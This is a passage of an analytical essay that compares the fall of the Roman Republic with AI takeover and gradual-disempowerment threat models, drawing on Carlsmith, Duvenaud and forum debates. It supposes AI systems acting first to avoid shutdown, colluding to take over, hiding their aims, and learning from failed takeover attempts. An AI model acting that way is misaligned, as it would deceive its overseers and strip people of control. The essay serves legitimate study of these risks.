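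Fear can also create a decisive moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand, while AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to move first. Octavian and the consuls of 32 BC were in a similar position when one consul denounced him in the Senate and he came back with armed men.

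*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats this as a problem of commitment. In its model, people halt an AI when they expect it to be most independent and to have the most bargaining power later. A binding agreement could remove the need to halt it, but the AI might one day outwit whoever enforced the agreement. People are therefore most likely to get a workable agreement while they still have leverage. Rome's agreements came late by this standard. When Octavian accepted a ten-year limit on his command in 27 BC, nobody could have made him keep to it.

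If gradual change gives the rising party no good moment to attack, as the argument about betrayal holds, it may also leave the losing party without a good moment to resist. A senator who opposed the renewal of 18 BC would have risked his career, and perhaps his life, to prevent a five-year extension. Officials who opposed one more use of an AI system would face far less danger, but they too would be fighting over something that looked small.

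### Several rivals instead of one

Octavian had rivals, and AI systems may have them too. Carlsmith's *On First Critical Tries in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Three of them have rough parallels in Rome.

| What would be enough for a takeover | Nearest Roman parallel |
|---|---|
| One system acts alone | None, since even Octavian needed soldiers to follow him |
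| Several systems agree to act together | Octavian, Antony and Lepidus make their bargain in 43 BC |
| Several act separately within a short time | Four men become emperor in about eighteen months in AD 68–69 |
| Several act separately over a long time | Sulla, Caesar and Octavian each defy the Senate between 88 and 31 BC |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over alone. But they may need other powerful AI systems to restrain it, and those systems might then be able to take over together. The Senate faced a similar problem in 43 BC, when it used Octavian against Antony and the two men joined forces against it within months.

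Competing AI systems could face a decisive moment that none of them had planned or agreed on. A war or disaster could raise many systems' chances of success at once. One system's attempt could also prompt others to act, because they hoped to share in its success or feared tighter controls if it failed. The legions at Mainz joined Vitellius's revolt in much the same way in AD 69.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about separate attempts spread over a long time, since people could notice each one and recover before the next. The Romans had decades between Sulla's march and Caesar's, but did not use them well enough to prevent the second. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, who is describing an opportunity to recover, but it is a reason not to count on extra time.

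Clara Collier makes a similar case for optimism in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get it right, because what they learn from weaker systems will still apply to stronger ones. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on a forum, accepts that this experience would help but denies that it amounts to a second chance, because a failed takeover attempt by a weak AI is not practice with one that could win. The reply compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier space flights would be useful but there would still be only one real attempt.

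The reply is right about the final test, and Collier is right that practice could improve the odds. But the challenger may be learning too. Octavian had seen Caesar assassinated after becoming dictator for life, and he refused the title. AI systems can also learn from earlier failures if reports of them enter their training data, so clumsy attempts could help later systems as well as the people trying to prevent the next attempt.

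Jedlička expects a gradual transition to contain several turning points, some leading to disempowerment and others to a backlash, new restrictions or open conflict. The Roman evidence fits this pattern better than it fits one smooth decline. But it cannot show that AI systems would have to gamble as Octavian did, because an AI that people trusted and which faced no serious rival might wait instead.

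### Whom a ruler needs

Augustus needed senators to govern the provinces and soldiers to hold them. AI systems that could do both jobs would have less reason to keep human offices, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse an order. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2025.

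The same change could affect a human ruler's allies. Forethought warns that someone who took power with the help of AI could later replace even the people who had supported the coup. Augustus was never free to do that, and he was still finding money for his veterans more than thirty years after Actium.

But a ruler can need a group without needing any particular member of it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI gives a person the full value of their cooperation only if it cannot get the same thing from someone else. Otherwise, people compete to provide it and settle for less. This describes the senators fairly well. Octavian expelled many of them and still had plenty of candidates to govern his provinces. The guardsmen of AD 41 acted together and got much better terms from Claudius.

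Rome's poor complicate the argument, because Augustus kept giving them grain and cash even though he had little need of their labour and less and less need of their votes. He had good reason to, since a hungry crowd could threaten to burn the Senate house with the senators inside. People who are no longer useful may still get something if they can cause trouble. Duvenaud, however, thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no work and could protest all day, a state would have to restrict them or collapse. Augustus had only a few thousand soldiers near Rome, so it made sense to buy peace, but a government with automated police might find repression cheaper than handouts.

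Rivalry among the powerful can also hurt everyone else. *Human-AI Mutualism* considers a population of AI systems that leave a share of their resources to humans. Less generous variants will spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as that share. For example, if the generous systems give up 5 per cent and a less generous one has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 10 per cent. Roman landowners suffered most while the generals were competing. The triumvirs needed money for a war and took it from the people on their proscription lists, whereas Augustus, with no rival left, could afford to buy land for his veterans. This counts against relying on competition between AI systems to protect people, though competition also gave the Senate a brief chance to play one general against another.

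*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, gives reasons to doubt that people would lose economic power just because they stopped earning wages. Some would still own the machines and receive the profits, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. On this view, power would probably become concentrated among a few people, and it is much less likely that everyone would lose it.

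Duvenaud replies that owners can lose out too. The English aristocracy held most of the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet missed most of the new wealth. He worries that people might own a vast machine economy on paper without understanding it or being able to enforce their claims. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but admits he has no decisive argument that people couldn't live comfortably on a small share for ever.

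The Roman case supports each side in part. The proscriptions showed that legal title did little to protect landowners when the men with the army wanted their land, but under Augustus many senators stayed rich after they had lost the power to govern. The prediction that a few people would end up in control also has some historical support. Matt Simonton, in a chapter of *How republics die*, argues that ancient Greek writers worried mostly about democracies becoming tyrannies, though in practice they were much more likely to become oligarchies.

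### Whether "disguise" is the right word

Augustus gave up titles and quiet provinces but never the main armies, which shows that he acted with a purpose. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to intend it, and the old offices may survive only because nobody has bothered to abolish them. Calling them a disguise implies that someone meant to deceive, when nobody may have.

The difference is smaller than it appears, because Augustus probably had no complete plan either. He revised his powers several times, and their time limit disappeared only after his death. Someone who wants to keep power can improvise, and later rulers can continue the work for their own reasons.

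*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether people could gradually lose power without villains or faulty AI. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. The notes argue that truthful AI systems would tell these people they were about to lose power, and that so small a group should be able to agree on a way to stop it. Their guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

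Critics answer that even a small group can fail to agree on who should give up what. Some leaders might also accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for life and left the consequences to others. Three men did reach an agreement in 43 BC, but only by dividing the spoils, and it broke down within about ten years.

The notes also describe how people could hide the change from themselves. Companies that hand more decisions to AI do well, and the people who run them adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Customers come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks, so other companies supply those systems. A minority still asks for the truth, and everyone else takes its warnings as an insult. This scenario is speculative, but it shows how people could be mistaken about who was in control even if no one had set out to deceive them.

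"Disguise" is still the right word for an AI that deliberately hides its aims, or for a leader who plants a secret loyalty in one. Such an AI might even prefer to take power gradually because that would be safer than a confrontation. From outside, its progress could look the same as ordinary automation.

Surviving forms can also draw attention to what has been lost. Tacitus still dated each year by its two consuls, as historians of the Republic had done. Lane calls this deliberately ironic, and cites the historian Miriam Griffin's view that it helped Tacitus expose the hypocrisy of Tiberius. Devereaux discusses Octavian's use of the old institutions under the heading "Republican Necromancy", which suits the period rather better than "disguise" because it implies that observers knew the Republic was dead.

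### Kings who kept their thrones

Britain's monarchy may be a closer parallel to human offices under AI than Rome is. Kings once held great power. Their successors still open Parliament and give their name to the tax authority, but ministers decide what to tax and how to spend the money. Duvenaud cites the monarchy as an example of people who started with every advantage and ended as figureheads.

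A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the British monarchy's loss of power was far from seamless. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne, and in France Louis XVI was executed after resisting his own assembly. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who did not. The reader concluded that the true parallel would be AI systems taking some countries by force and the rest then surrendering without a fight.

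Rome fits this objection very well. The senators who accepted the settlement of 27 BC had lived through the proscriptions, so they voted calmly partly because of the earlier killing. If the peaceful stage of a transfer of power usually depends on a violent one, the case for gradual disempowerment loses two of its best historical examples.

The objection does not cover everything, though. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no British monarch has done so since. The right still exists in law, and nobody in 1708 could have known that this was the last time it would be used. The memory of Charles I may explain why monarchs became cautious, but it can hardly explain on its own why the power faded over the next three centuries. Violence probably decided who would win an open conflict, and the power then faded through habit.

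Another reader suggested that kings had also lost their purpose. Medieval lords put up with a king because he settled their disputes, and he depended on their support. When kings tried to rule without the lords, that reason for having a king weakened. If AI systems could settle disputes more quickly and fairly than human ministers, citizens might likewise have less reason to defend the ministers' power.

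### Whether power could be handed back

One argument, made on a forum in 2026, is that AI systems that take over important decisions might later return them to humans. The systems might conclude that the handover had been a mistake by people's own standards, finish a limited task such as stopping a dangerous rival AI, or find that they could not make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. Even a system with bad values might be honest enough to admit it and step aside. On this view, people should keep their parliaments and courts in working order so that there is someone to hand power back to.

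A reader replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough. People who only review an AI's proposals do not practise forming their own, choosing between them under pressure or carrying out the choice. Their comments could sound competent for years after they had lost those abilities. An AI that did the work well would make the problem worse, because it would be hard to justify paying people to practise it.

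In AD 41 the Roman Senate met every condition in the argument for preservation, and it still lost control within two days. It failed mainly because it could no longer act together against a ruler or make soldiers obey its decisions, rather than from lack of practice. Many senators still had experience governing provinces and commanding legions. An assembly that used AI for everything might lack those individual skills as well.

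In AD 41 nobody was offering the senators power, and they also had to contend with a Guard that wanted an emperor. If the AI systems that ran a country's police and army chose to obey its parliament again, the parliament would not have to overcome them. So the Senate's failure does not show that a willing return of power would fail.

Sulla is a more encouraging precedent. He resigned his dictatorship after no more than about three years, and consuls and Senate governed again, though he had killed many of his opponents and rewritten the rules. Senators in his day had held office before he took power, whereas by AD 41, seventy-one years had passed since Actium. Two cases cannot prove that the length of the interruption made the difference, but they suggest that a promise to return power in three years deserves much more confidence than a promise to return it in seventy.

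Senators hesitated to accept when Tiberius proposed to share the government in AD 14. A parliament could likewise suspect a trap if an AI offered to step down, particularly if the parliament relied on the same AI to assess whether the offer was sincere.

Surviving institutions can do some good even if supreme power never returns to them. Lane says Tacitus admired his father-in-law Agricola, who governed Britain well under the tyrant Domitian, as proof that a man could be great under a bad emperor. But she regards Agricola as an exception, and warns that as autocracy takes hold "there will be fewer and fewer good choices to be had". A court that still corrects ordinary injustices is worth keeping for that alone. If people also want it to be able to take back larger decisions, its judges will have to keep making some of them without AI, even when an AI could make them faster and with fewer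 mistakes.
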